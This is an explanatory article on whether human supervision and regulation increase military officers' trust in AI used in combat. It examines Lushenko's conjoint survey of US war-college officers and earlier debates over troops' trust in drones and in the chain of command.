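# Human and regulatory oversight as conditions for soldiers' trust in AI in combat

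## What trust and oversight mean when soldiers use AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, propose targets, plan operations and, in some weapons, choose what to attack. Soldiers who work with these systems are supervised by commanders, who must follow the rules of defence ministries, legislatures and international law. Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether this supervision makes soldiers more willing to use the systems, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines trust and oversight.

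An officer on night duty in a headquarters might receive a strike recommendation from a program that compares drone video with intercepted radio traffic. The program has marked a farmhouse as a probable enemy command post, but the officer cannot see how it weighed its evidence. If the program is right, the people inside may leave within twenty minutes, but if it is wrong, the strike could kill a family. The officer can send the recommendation up for approval, ask for a second look, or let it drop.

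### Who decides, the person or the machine

The program in this example is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends a target, a route or a plan and leaves the decision to a person. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) examines, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once active, can select and engage targets without human intervention. Soldiers seem to distinguish between the two. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites research in which soldiers judged AI on the battlefield differently from AI in leaders' deliberations.

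A human can hold one of three positions towards such a system. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a person "in the loop", whose positive input the system needs before it acts, and a person "on the loop", who supervises it. Under full autonomy, the system runs for a time with no human supervision. For example, the operator of an air-defence battery might have to approve each shot, might watch it fire and stop it when something looks wrong, or might not be supervising it at all.

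The labels can overlap. Lushenko uses "on the loop" for people who supervise the recommendations of algorithms, though "in the loop" would fit as well if nothing happens until the person agrees. Neither label establishes how much control the person has. As *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* points out, an operator who reflexively approves whatever the system recommends exercises little judgement, if any. Elke Schwarz, a scholar whom Lushenko quotes, sets much stricter conditions for supervision. The user must have adequate information about the target, the system and the context, and there must be time to intervene. The system must also be predictable and tested, and its operators must be trained. The officer in the headquarters is in the loop by any definition, but with twenty minutes and no view of the program's evidence, that officer probably does not meet Schwarz's conditions.

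### Trust, support and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will perform as expected, strong enough to make them willing to use it. Some researchers separate the belief from the willingness. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, the political scientists Macdonald and Schneider (2018) call the belief that an aircraft can do the job "confidence" and reserve "trust" for the willingness to use it. Under their definitions, a platoon leader who thinks a targeting program is accurate, but will not let it pick targets near the platoon, has confidence without trust. Lushenko combines the two, defining trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected.

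Support is approval of a system's adoption, and people can give it without being in danger themselves. According to a survey summary on the website Political Violence at a Glance, the American public was on average twice as likely to support uncrewed air strikes as crewed ones, and six times as likely to choose them when American aircrew were in danger. The troops Macdonald and Schneider surveyed, who would be on the ground beneath those strikes, tended to prefer crewed aircraft. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) treated support and trust as separate quantities in survey experiments on the US public.

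Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. An order can make soldiers rely on a system they do not trust. Early in the Iraq War, in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. In both cases people made the final decision to fire, acting on incorrect signals from their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues recount that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In 1983 the Soviet watch officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of five American missile launches, which the system rated at its highest level of confidence. He put the odds of a real attack at about even, but reported a malfunction instead of acting on the warning.

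The Patriot crews lacked calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Military documents often call this "justified confidence". Too much trust can lead to automation bias (following a machine's advice when it is wrong), and too little can lead to algorithm aversion (rejecting the advice when it is right). Lushenko acknowledges that the trust he measures may be a "false positive", something close to over-reliance. Officers' reports that they trust a system more under one arrangement than another do not establish whether they should.

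### Reliability or comradeship

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* notes that writers on autonomous weapons often define trust by a system's reliability and predictability. In this sense, a soldier trusts a targeting program the way a pilot trusts an altimeter. Lushenko uses this definition, partly because an experiment can measure this kind of trust. For him, trust depends on how the system is expected to perform and on the user's vulnerability if it fails. He leaves out legitimacy and rightful conduct, which matter when people trust a court or a politician. He treats "predictability-based trust", a term he takes from the scholars Roff and Danks, as another name for the same idea.

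But soldiers also speak of trust in each other, and there the word seems to mean more than regular behaviour. A trusted comrade shares the danger and cares how things turn out. *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (Schneider and Macdonald, 2016) reports that air-strike controllers, when describing what they want from a pilot overhead, said little about weapons and a lot about whether the pilot had "skin in the game". One controller, speaking of the pilots of the A-10, a slow jet built to support ground troops, said that "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform". Software has no such personal stake. Lushenko concedes that his definition of trust assumes people can trust a machine's actions as they trust a human's behaviour, and he cites research that suggests they may not be able to. Zwald and colleagues measured both trust in a system's reliability and interpersonal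 trust in it.

The role of oversight depends on what soldiers mean by trust. If they mean only predictability, test results could in principle provide it, and a human supervisor adds to it only by catching errors. If they want something closer to comradeship, no test record will be enough, and a human in charge might provide what the machine cannot. An officer who ticks "strongly trust" on a questionnaire could mean either, which makes survey results harder to interpret than they seem.

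### Human oversight and regulatory oversight

Human oversight means that people in the chain of command control or supervise a system. In the farmhouse case, they include the commander who must approve the strike and anyone on the watch who can switch the program off. Regulatory oversight means rules and checks from above the unit, set by a defence ministry, a legislature, or national or international law. Most of it took place long before that night, when lawyers reviewed the program or legislators attached conditions to its purchase.

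A force can have human oversight without regulatory oversight, or the reverse. A commander might approve every strike that a program proposes even though no lawyer has examined the program, and a weapon that has passed every review might operate without human supervision. In a summary of his research for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lushenko groups human supervision with a system's technical specifications, such as precision, and treats regulatory oversight as a separate factor. Two phrases from the diplomatic debate, "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement", blur the distinction somewhat because they are proposals for rules about what humans in the chain of command must do. Lushenko observes that people often use the phrases interchangeably, and there is little international consensus on either.

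Soldiers probably learn about human and regulatory oversight in different ways. The officer knows the colonel who approves strikes and has seen how carefully the colonel reads, but may know of the legal review only from a line in a briefing.

### From the arrangement to what the soldier does

Oversight affects an officer's conduct partly through the officer's trust in the program. For example, a rule may require a colonel to approve any strike the program proposes. The officer may believe that the colonel checks the evidence, or that the colonel signs everything, and this belief affects how much the officer trusts the program. Trust, along with orders, fatigue and time pressure, then affects how much the officer relies on it. The result may be a destroyed command post or a dead family. Those who learn of the result revise their trust and carry that change into the next shift.

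Any of these steps can fail. An officer who has never heard of the legal review cannot be reassured by it. A false belief may increase trust as much as a true one. For example, an officer may trust the program because they believe the colonel checks its recommendations carefully, when the colonel actually signs everything. Lushenko notes that users also sometimes trust AI "by proxy" because they have watched others work with it, and he expects leaders' approval to have a strong influence in the military. The rule can also increase reliance on the program without increasing trust in it, as when an officer forwards a doubtful recommendation because they trust the colonel to catch any mistake.

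There is some evidence on the last step, in which results change trust. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed more than 200 hours of Canadian flight-test data from 2021 to 2023. They argue that the usual models, which list the factors behind trust, are static, and they trace how changes in those factors change trust and behaviour over time. Participants in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) expected people who work with robots to trust them more as the robots improve, but added the proverb "trust comes on foot but goes on horseback". These expectations were untested, but they fit the idea that one bad result can undo a long run of good ones. Surveys usually measure trust at only one point in this cycle.

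### The air controllers and the drones

Research on soldiers' trust in AI follows an earlier argument about drones. From 2014 to early 2015, Schneider and Macdonald questioned American joint terminal attack controllers, who call in air strikes for the ground commander, and joint fires observers, who help them with targeting information. In 2016 they reported the total as about 500 surveys and interviews, but two years later they reported it as about 450 people. The survey described situations that differed in the risk to aircrew, ground troops, the mission and civilians, and asked respondents to choose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The findings appeared in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in December 2017, and a journal article followed in 2019.

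Controllers and observers preferred crewed aircraft to drones, most of all when troops were in danger. When the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90 percent chose the crewed aircraft. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes that figure to dispute it. When both aircrew and ground troops faced high risk, the share was 63 percent, according to another critique, *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018). In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one A-10 with a pilot in it than ten flown remotely. Schneider and Macdonald attributed the preference to a "warm fuzzy" feeling that troops got from a pilot overhead but not from a distant drone crew.

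Askonas and Howard attributed the result to unfamiliarity, since few controllers outside special operations had worked with armed drones before about 2010. Howard had directed air strikes in Iraq himself. They also knew of one documented case of friendly fire on US troops from a drone in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens from crewed aircraft, though they acknowledged that there were more crewed aircraft. They argued that remote flying allows extra checks on a strike. However, at least four groups of people had approved the one drone strike that hit US troops, which casts doubt on that argument.

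Macdonald and Schneider tested whether familiarity with drones affected preferences and found little evidence that it did. Neither service in Iraq or Afghanistan nor having controlled armed drones in combat made a significant difference. Respondents with an above-average share of drone work liked drones slightly more, but a gap that large would occur by chance about three times in ten if experience made no difference (p = 0.308). Preference for drones doubled among those with more personal contact with drone pilots, but this was not significant either (p = 0.11). Macdonald and Schneider took these results as a hint that experience might help, but the results are weak evidence either way.

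The longest reply came from Anderson and colleagues, a group of nine that included senior pilots of the drones in question, the Predator and the Reaper. They criticised the sample because respondents had recruited one another, which tends to bring in people who think alike. They also objected that observers are not certified to control strikes and that about half of the Marine controllers were themselves aircrew from crewed aircraft. In the fighting for Sirte, in Libya, they pointed out, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", at times within 25 metres of friendly forces. They argued that if trust means willingness to use an aircraft, controllers had plainly shown it.

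The criticism is fair by Macdonald and Schneider's own definition. But strike counts measure reliance, and they depend on which aircraft was overhead and whose weapon suited the street. They cannot show which aircraft a controller would have chosen if both had been available, and Anderson and colleagues allow that a narrower claim about preference was "worth exploring". The survey is best read as evidence of such a preference in a non-random sample, at a time when the campaign against Islamic State had barely begun. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepted that the troops had real concerns but disputed the remedy. His *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) argued that better drones could address many of those concerns, beginning with the narrow "soda straw" view that remote pilots have of the battlefield.

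The objection that matters most for AI is that every aircraft in the survey was under human control. A controller who talks to a Reaper is talking to its human crew, and Anderson and colleagues saw no reason to call this human-machine teaming when the same conversation with a fighter pilot is not. If the preference was real, human control alone did not satisfy these troops, and it also mattered to them where the human sat and what that person stood to lose. The survey could not show how they would regard a machine that makes the judgement itself. Anderson and colleagues quote James Mattis, then US defence secretary, who said that a drone has someone flying it and that "A.I. is fundamentally different". In October 2023 Lushenko asked officers at two American war colleges directly about AI.

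## An experiment on what makes senior US officers trust military AI

The officers were students at the US Army War College and the Naval War College. The services draw their generals and admirals from such officers. Most were between 36 and 55. Lushenko deliberately included a large share of field-grade officers (majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels in the Army). Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to his summary for the Modern War Institute. He published the full study in January 2026 and describes it as the first experimental evidence on what shapes military trust in AI.

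Human control and regulation each increased the officers' stated trust by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Very heavy civilian losses reduced it by more than a point.

### Nine profiles with nine features

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people rate profiles whose features vary at random. Each officer imagined a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI technology to fight an enemy of comparable strength. The officer then read nine profiles of the technology, one at a time, and rated their trust in each from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

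Four of the nine features described the technology. It could operate on the ground, in the air or in space, and its purpose could be strikes or something non-lethal, such as collecting intelligence, relaying communications or protecting troops. Its precision was moderate, substantial or maximum. Control could be manual, mixed-initiative (shared between human and machine) or fully autonomous. Three features described results: how many civilians died, how many soldiers the technology saved, and whether it contributed a little, moderately or a lot to the mission. Another was regulation, which could be absent, American or international. The last was a foreign country that had also adopted the technology: China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia.

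A computer chose each feature at random, with every level equally likely. One officer might therefore have read about a fully autonomous aircraft that carries out strikes with maximum precision under US regulation, kills 20 to 22 civilians and saves 200 to 220 soldiers, while another might have read about the same aircraft with no regulation.

The random draw allows conclusions about cause. In a conjoint experiment, regulated systems are no more accurate on average than unregulated ones, so a difference in trust must come from the regulation. If a survey simply asked officers whether they trusted regulated AI more, many might assume that it was also more accurate, and nobody could tell whether they were responding to the regulation or the assumed accuracy. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) brought the method into political science because ordinary survey experiments could not identify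 which part of a complex description had influenced people.

Lushenko also checked how carefully the officers answered. He showed them the same profile before and after the main nine, and their two ratings agreed 87 percent of the time. He treated finishing in less than one minute or more than ten as a possible sign of inattention, and his results held when he accounted for attentiveness. Even an officer who took ten minutes had only about a minute for each profile, so the ratings are quick impressions.

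The survey produced more than 800 ratings from fewer than 100 officers. An officer who distrusts AI will tend to give low ratings throughout, so nine ratings from one person contain less information than nine ratings from nine people. Lushenko accounts for this by grouping each officer's answers together when estimating the margin of error. This adjustment does not make the sample more representative, and in the Modern War Institute summary he calls it a convenience sample that represents neither the US military as a whole nor the Army or Navy.

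### How to read the results

Lushenko converted the ratings from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so a rating of 1 becomes 0, a 3 becomes .50 and a 5 becomes 1. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 gives the original rating. He then reports two kinds of figures.

The first is the marginal mean, which *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes as the level of favourability towards all profiles with a given feature level, whatever their other features. If *Y* is the rescaled rating and *ℓ* is a level such as full autonomy, then

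$$\text{marginal mean}(\ell) = E[\,Y \mid \text{the profile contains } \ell\,]$$

where *E* means the average. The marginal mean for full autonomy is thus the average rating of every fully autonomous system in the survey, good or bad.

The second figure is the average marginal component effect. It is the change in the average rating when one feature switches from a baseline level to another level and everything else stays the same. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives a formal definition. If *ℓ*₀ is the baseline level, *a* is a combination of all the other features, and *Ȳ* is the average rating that a profile would receive, then

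$$\text{effect}(\ell, \ell_0) = E_a[\,\bar{Y}(\ell, a) - \bar{Y}(\ell_0, a)\,]$$

The formula compares two profiles that differ in one feature and averages the difference over all combinations of the other features. Because the computer assigned the features at random, subtracting one marginal mean from another estimates the effect. The marginal mean was .70 for systems with maximum precision and .59 for those with moderate precision, so the estimated effect is .11, the same figure that Lushenko obtained by regression.

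Lushenko's officers gave ratings, so an effect of .11 means that the average rating rose by .11 on the rescaled scale, not that 11 percent more officers came to trust the system. Lushenko sometimes describes his results as changes in the probability of trust. That is similar to how effects are described in the many conjoint experiments that ask people to choose between two profiles, where an effect is a change in the probability that people choose a profile.

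### Shared control earned more trust than full autonomy or manual operation

Officers trusted mixed-initiative systems most, giving them an average rating of .68 (95 percent confidence interval, .65 to .71). Fully autonomous systems averaged .59 (.56 to .62), so full autonomy lowered trust by .09 (p < .001).

Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than mixed-initiative ones, though more than fully autonomous ones, so their trust did not always increase with human control. They may have thought that manual operation loses the speed or accuracy that makes AI useful, or have seen enough human error to welcome some help from AI. Lushenko thinks this pattern shows how hard it is for officers to decide on the right amount of oversight.

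In their written comments, the officers were firmer about full autonomy than about any other aspect of control. One insisted that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Another expected never to trust AI fully, however good it became, but accepted that it would be a large part of the future. A third wanted precision above 95 percent from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable". This officer seems to have seen accuracy as a partial substitute for human control, and accountability as one benefit of that control.

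The purpose of the system also made a difference. In Lushenko's analysis of combinations of autonomy and purpose, fully autonomous strike systems had an estimate of −.12 (p < .01). Mixed-initiative systems had positive estimates when they collected intelligence (.10, p < .10), relayed communications (.11, p < .05) or protected troops (.11, p < .05). Each figure probably compares a combination with a mixed-initiative strike system, since that was the baseline in the main analysis. If so, full autonomy lowered trust by .12 in strikes, compared with .09 on average, and the −.12 should not be added to the −.09. The choice of baseline matters a good deal for such figures, and Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) showed in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* that it can change the size and even the direction of differences in effects between groups of respondents.

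These results concern how much the machine does by itself. The profiles did not describe how carefully the human in a mixed-initiative system checks what the machine proposes. Officers who preferred shared control may have pictured a careful supervisor. The experiment therefore shows that a promise of human control raises trust, but not how much control an officer would need to see before believing the promise.

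### Regulation mattered, but not clearly because it was international

International regulation raised trust by .09 compared with no regulation (p < .01). When Lushenko controlled for officers' other views, such as their political ideology, the increase was .10 (p < .001). He had predicted that international regulation would produce the most trust, partly because it could spread accountability for outcomes such as civilian casualties. In November 2023, Lushenko (2023) previewed the finding in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* as one about "both domestic but especially international regulation". The 2026 article also emphasises international regulation.

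The averages do not support that emphasis. Officers gave systems under international regulation an average rating of .67 (.64 to .70) and systems under US regulation .66 (.63 to .69). The difference, four hundredths of a point on the original scale, was not statistically significant. If international regulation raised trust by .09 to reach .67, the average without regulation must have been about .58, so US regulation raised it by about .08. Nearly all of the gain seems to come from having some regulation above the military unit, whether US or international. With so few officers, the experiment could have missed a small preference for either kind.

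At least one officer held the view that Lushenko stresses. This officer trusted US regulation but thought international oversight was necessary to ensure that forces complied with international law. Others said only that a lack of oversight lowered their trust. The comments help explain why officers might value regulation, but they cannot establish a general preference for international regulation that the officers' ratings do not show.

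It is also unclear what the officers understood by "international regulation". They may have thought of a treaty, an inspection, or simply good conduct, since the levels of this feature identified where the rules came from but not what they required or who would enforce them. In his Modern War Institute summary, Lushenko describes the same result as greater trust in systems whose use aligns with international law. But an army can use an AI system lawfully or unlawfully whether or not an international body regulates it.

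Officers trusted regulated systems more even when the technology was expected to make the mission more successful, and even when they read that China or Russia had adopted it. Opponents of restricting military AI often argue that rivals will not restrict theirs, but this argument does not seem to have affected these officers' trust.

The identity of the other country had no detectable average effect. Some officers wrote that they felt less confident when an adversary used the same technology, and one reasoned that China might by then have developed ways to counter it. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) explains how such comments can coexist with an average effect near zero. The average is taken over all respondents and all the other features, so if some officers trust a system less because China has it and others trust it more, the two reactions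 cancel out. Officers on average also did not care whether the technology operated on land, in the air or in space, although Lushenko had expected them to trust ground-based systems most. Opposing reactions may have cancelled out here too.

### How oversight compares with precision and civilian deaths

The effects are easier to judge on the five-point scale the officers used. An effect of .09 on the rescaled scale is .09 × 4, or .36 points, on the five-point scale. The average would change by that much if 36 of every 100 ratings rose by one step, say from 3 to 4, and the rest stayed the same. The table gives the main effects from Lushenko's model without controls.

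| Change in the profile | Effect (0 to 1) | Points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +.11 | +0.44 |
| International regulation instead of none | +.09 | +0.36 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +.07 | +0.28 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +.05 | +0.20 |
| Full autonomy instead of mixed initiative | −.09 | −0.36 |
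| Highest civilian deaths instead of 0 to 2 | −.31 | −1.24 |

Making an unregulated mixed-initiative system fully autonomous lowers officers' average trust by .36 points, and then placing it under international regulation raises trust by the same amount. Officers would thus trust an internationally regulated system that acts alone about as much as an unregulated one that shares control with a human. When control variables are included, the gain from regulation is .10 instead of .09, so the two effects still nearly cancel out.

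If the system also causes the highest level of civilian deaths, which one officer's comment suggests was between one and two thousand, trust falls by a further 1.24 points. International regulation and a return to shared control each recover .36 points, which still leaves trust about half a point lower than for an unregulated, fully autonomous system that kills almost nobody. Maximum precision would add another .44 points, nearly making up the rest of the loss. This arithmetic assumes that the effects add up, which the results for autonomous strike systems suggest is only roughly true.

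The size of an effect depends on how far apart a feature's levels are, so these results don't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about regulation. The civilian feature ranged from almost no deaths to a massacre, while the regulation feature changed only a label. If the worst profile had involved 20 deaths, the civilian effect would probably have been much smaller, and a detailed description of a strict inspection regime might have raised trust by more than .09. The comparison does show that no form of oversight in the experiment could make up for a catastrophic record.

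The mixture of profiles also affects the figures. The computer gave every level the same chance, so systems that killed hundreds or thousands of civilians appeared as often as systems that killed almost none. Lushenko concedes that some combinations were unrealistic, such as a communications relay that kills civilians, and cites de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, who study how the choice of profiles affects what researchers can infer about the real world from a conjoint experiment. He defends the choice by arguing that military planners also face uncertainty and incomplete information. They may, but they do not expect a radio relay to kill as many civilians as a bomber. If regulation matters more for dangerous systems than for safe ones, its average effect across this mixture will not match its effect for the systems an army would buy.

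The officers' average ratings were slightly favourable to military AI, although Lushenko presents them as sceptical. The platform and the other adopters made little difference, and the averages for both were around .65, or 3.6 on the five-point scale. Even fully autonomous systems averaged about 3.4. Of the averages he reports in the article, only the one for the highest level of civilian deaths was below the midpoint, at .47, or about 2.9. The officers are better described as conditional than sceptical, because they were willing to trust a good deal of military AI and adjusted that trust when its behaviour or supervision changed.

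Their comments on casualties were also conditional. One officer refused to trust any system that killed a thousand or more civilians to save a soldier or two, but would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers as it killed civilians. Officers rated systems lower if they killed more than 20 to 22 civilians, no matter how much the systems contributed to the mission.

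### Trust in a system whose results the officer already knows

Trust in Lushenko's sense concerns expected performance, but the profile of each system already gave his officers its precision, the number of civilians it killed, the number of soldiers it saved and its value to the mission. Their task was therefore more like reviewing an operation afterward than like the decision in the farmhouse case, where the officer on night duty has to choose whether to rely on the program before learning who was inside.

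This affects how to interpret low ratings for systems that have killed civilians. An officer may rate a system that has killed a thousand people poorly because they doubt it will work properly next time, which is a lack of trust in Lushenko's sense. But the officer may also think the system worked exactly as designed and condemn it, which is closer to withholding support.

One reason to want a regulator or a human supervisor is that they make good results more likely. That reason matters less when officers already know the results, yet regulation still increased trust by about .09. Some of the increase could reflect worries about failures that the profile did not mention, such as what the system might do in a different battle. The rest may have little to do with expected performance. Officers may regard a regulated system as more legitimate, or may feel safer from blame when they use it.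 A rating of 1 to 5 cannot separate these explanations.

Lushenko also points out that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that go with decisions in a crisis. He adds that it measured attitudes only once, and cites research in which people's trust in AI starts high and declines as they encounter its mistakes.

### Congressional approval

Lushenko also reports that officers who endorsed congressional approval for military AI rated their trust .14 higher than others did, or about .56 points on the original scale. This difference is larger than the effect of international regulation, and he interprets it as further evidence that oversight builds trust.

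But the two figures come from different kinds of evidence. The computer decided at random which profiles had regulation, whereas the officers' opinions about Congress were their own, and Lushenko asked for them after the officers had rated the profiles. He writes at one point that congressional authorisation "enhances" trust, but the .14 compares officers with different opinions, not systems with and without authorisation. The influence could easily run the other way, since an officer who already trusts AI has more reason to want Congress to approve it. Something else, such as a general confidence in American institutions, could also produce both attitudes.

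The statistical support is also weak. The result passed Lushenko's threshold of p < .10 but is not reported as passing the more usual .05. It was also the only additional finding when he looked for other characteristics of the officers that might explain their trust. Such searches tend to produce findings by chance. If a researcher tests ten characteristics that are unrelated to one another and have no real effect, the chance that at least one will pass a threshold of .10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

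Lushenko suggests that officers may value approval by political leaders because it shields commanders from blame when something goes wrong. He also cites research that seems to conflict with this, in which service members preferred Congress to leave the planning and conduct of drone strikes to the military. Both could be true, since an officer may want Congress to decide whether the Army can have a targeting program at all but not want legislators to weigh in on individual targets.

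### The war room or the battlefield

The title of Lushenko's article places his experiment in the "war room", and throughout he describes the results as evidence about trust in AI for "strategic-level decision-making", by which he means leaders' debates about whether and how to use force. But the officers read about Army forces using a new technology in a large war, and the profiles described platforms, strikes, and soldiers saved. The scenario did not include an AI system that advises a president or a general on whether to escalate a crisis.

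In the Modern War Institute summary in January 2024, Lushenko presented the same survey as a study of whether service members would work with AI "on the battlefield". By June 2025, he had adopted the strategic description in a conference abstract. The earlier description fits the survey's questions better.

Lushenko argues that the distinction matters less than it seems, because senior officers have to connect battlefield tactics with strategy and probably judge AI by similar standards at every level. He cites a 2025 study of British officers in support, although its title refers to human augmentation, not AI. He recommends that researchers who doubt his argument repeat the survey with scenarios explicitly about strategic decisions, such as deterrence or how to end a war. Until someone does, the current results are best taken as evidence about AI in combat.

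A companion experiment gives another reason for caution about applying these results to every level of command. Lushenko ran it at the same two colleges in October 2023 and varied the level of decision directly. In that experiment, the officers' trust did depend on the level.

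## The chain of command: who decides, and at what level

Several people share authority over a strike. Before the officer on night duty reads the farmhouse recommendation, politicians, a commander, lawyers and software engineers, whom the officer may never have met, have already settled much of what can happen next. This section follows that authority from the government down to the machine, which makes the results of Lushenko's companion experiment easier to interpret.

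### From the government to the machine

Political leaders decide whether to fight and for what purpose, and they can also bar machines from making certain decisions. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) recalls a 2024 joint statement in which the United States and China agreed that AI should have no authority to launch nuclear weapons. Soldiers see little of these political decisions beyond public statements and the opening lines of an order. AI can change what leaders know and how quickly they feel they must act. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that existing systems could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis and speed up escalation. A soldier cannot tell whether the leaders who approved an operation relied on such a system.

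The commander turns the political aim into a commander's intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which defines this as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". Soldiers probably see this step best, since they often hear the intent from the commander and can ask what it means. A lieutenant who knows the purpose is to stop the enemy using a road can leave its bridge standing if the enemy has already gone. A targeting program usually needs someone to convert the purpose into target types, areas and priorities, and it cannot take account of anything left out. Newer language models can process the order itself, but a soldier cannot easily check how they interpreted it.

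AI may also influence the intent, for example when a commander chooses among plans that a program has drafted. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders who defer to software stop developing *coup d'œil*, the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's term for the rapid grasp of a whole situation. Confirming this would take years of observing commanders.

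Rules of engagement set out when, where and against whom soldiers may use force. Soldiers learn them in briefings and can argue about what they mean. When a machine helps choose targets, the rules are also written in code, which may not match the version soldiers learned. If the rules require positive identification of an enemy headquarters and the program marks a farmhouse as a "probable" one, whether "probable" is good enough depends on a cut-off that somebody chose and the officer may not know. Lushenko writes that systems without human supervision operate only "ostensibly" within the rules of engagement.

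Engagement authority is the power to approve an attack, held at a stated level of command. A force might let a captain approve a strike on a tank in open country but require a general's approval for any strike near houses. Soldiers generally know who holds this authority, because they have to call that person.

AI puts pressure on officers with engagement authority by giving them more targets to approve. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, analysts in Israel used to identify some 50 targets in a year, but later reportedly identified up to 100 in a single day. If an approving officer spent half an hour on each, 100 targets would take fifty hours. The force must then spend less time on each target or give the authority to more people, many of them more junior. Either way, it could still truthfully say that a human approves every strike.

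Speed has a similar effect. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may be too fast for people to authenticate targets, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

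Some of the time saved comes from removing people who used to handle target information before it reached the shooter. The Greek news site Newsbomb's *Πώς η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη αλλάζει τον πόλεμο* quotes Major General Jeth Rey, one of those in charge of the US Army's new command system. He said staff used to calculate the distance to a target in an Excel spreadsheet, then pass the information from one organisation to another until it reached those who would act on it. That could take minutes or even days, and now takes minutes or seconds. But each organisation that handled the information had a chance to notice a mistake.

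Operators see the screen and sometimes the target, but little of what happened higher up. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute quoted in Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, operators and their commanders should verify AI-generated targets independently, but they may become too willing to defer to the AI. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* describes the operator's power to override a system in real time as fragile, because in a fast fight the operator has no better information than the system and far less capacity to process it. If so, people have more control earlier, when they configure the system.

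These settings determine what counts as a target, how certain the system must be, and where and for how long it may search. They can be the last human decision before an attack. On 6 July 2026, a group of Russian drones flew at the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with no operator able to control them. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that the drones' developers had trained them to target fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three. The only human decisions in the attack were the choice of target type, the training and the launch.

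Soldiers can see almost nothing of this last step, and their superiors may not see much more. After reports that AI-assisted strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI was involved (Hehir, 2026, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*).

Each level of the chain of command gives orders based on information passed up from below. According to Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, a Japanese account of CNN reporting, the US military received intelligence in spring 2026 that a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Aircraft took off with armed troops to board it, but minutes before the operation, officials who had kept checking discovered that the intelligence was false. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model that misidentified the cargo, apparently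 by mixing secret signals intelligence with material from the internet. A human commander held the final decision throughout, and human checking stopped the operation. But the false claim had already passed through enough of the chain to put troops in the air, and they could hardly have known that it came from a language model.

### The effect of level on officers' trust

Lushenko's second experiment reduced this chain to two levels. He randomly assigned officers at the two war colleges to one of five groups. Four groups read about AI used for either tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic deliberations about the aims of the war, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth, a baseline group, read a scenario that did not vary these features. Each officer rated their trust and support from 1 to 5. Lushenko published the results in *AI and the future of warfare* (Bulletin of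 the Atomic Scientists, 2023), where he also previewed his conjoint study.

When the AI worked at the strategic level, officers' trust was 18.8 percent lower under machine oversight and 10.5 percent lower under human oversight than in the baseline group, whose scenario left the AI's role open. Human oversight thus seems to have prevented a little under half of the loss.

Both falls were statistically significant when Lushenko compared group averages, but only the fall under machine oversight was significant when he estimated the change in the probability of trust. He does not report a direct test between the two strategic groups, which would isolate the effect of oversight. The article also does not give the number of officers. If it was similar to the nearly 100 in the conjoint study, each group had only about twenty.

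The evidence on tactical AI is more limited. The only figure in the article's text is a change in support of "around 6.5 percent" from the baseline when tactical AI was under machine oversight, and the text does not state whether support rose or fell. Officers supported this use more than the other three, but they preferred it to AI in general only if support rose. The text gives no figures for trust in either tactical group, so it does not establish that human oversight made officers trust battlefield AI more. The conjoint experiment, in which full autonomy lowered trust, is better evidence on that question.

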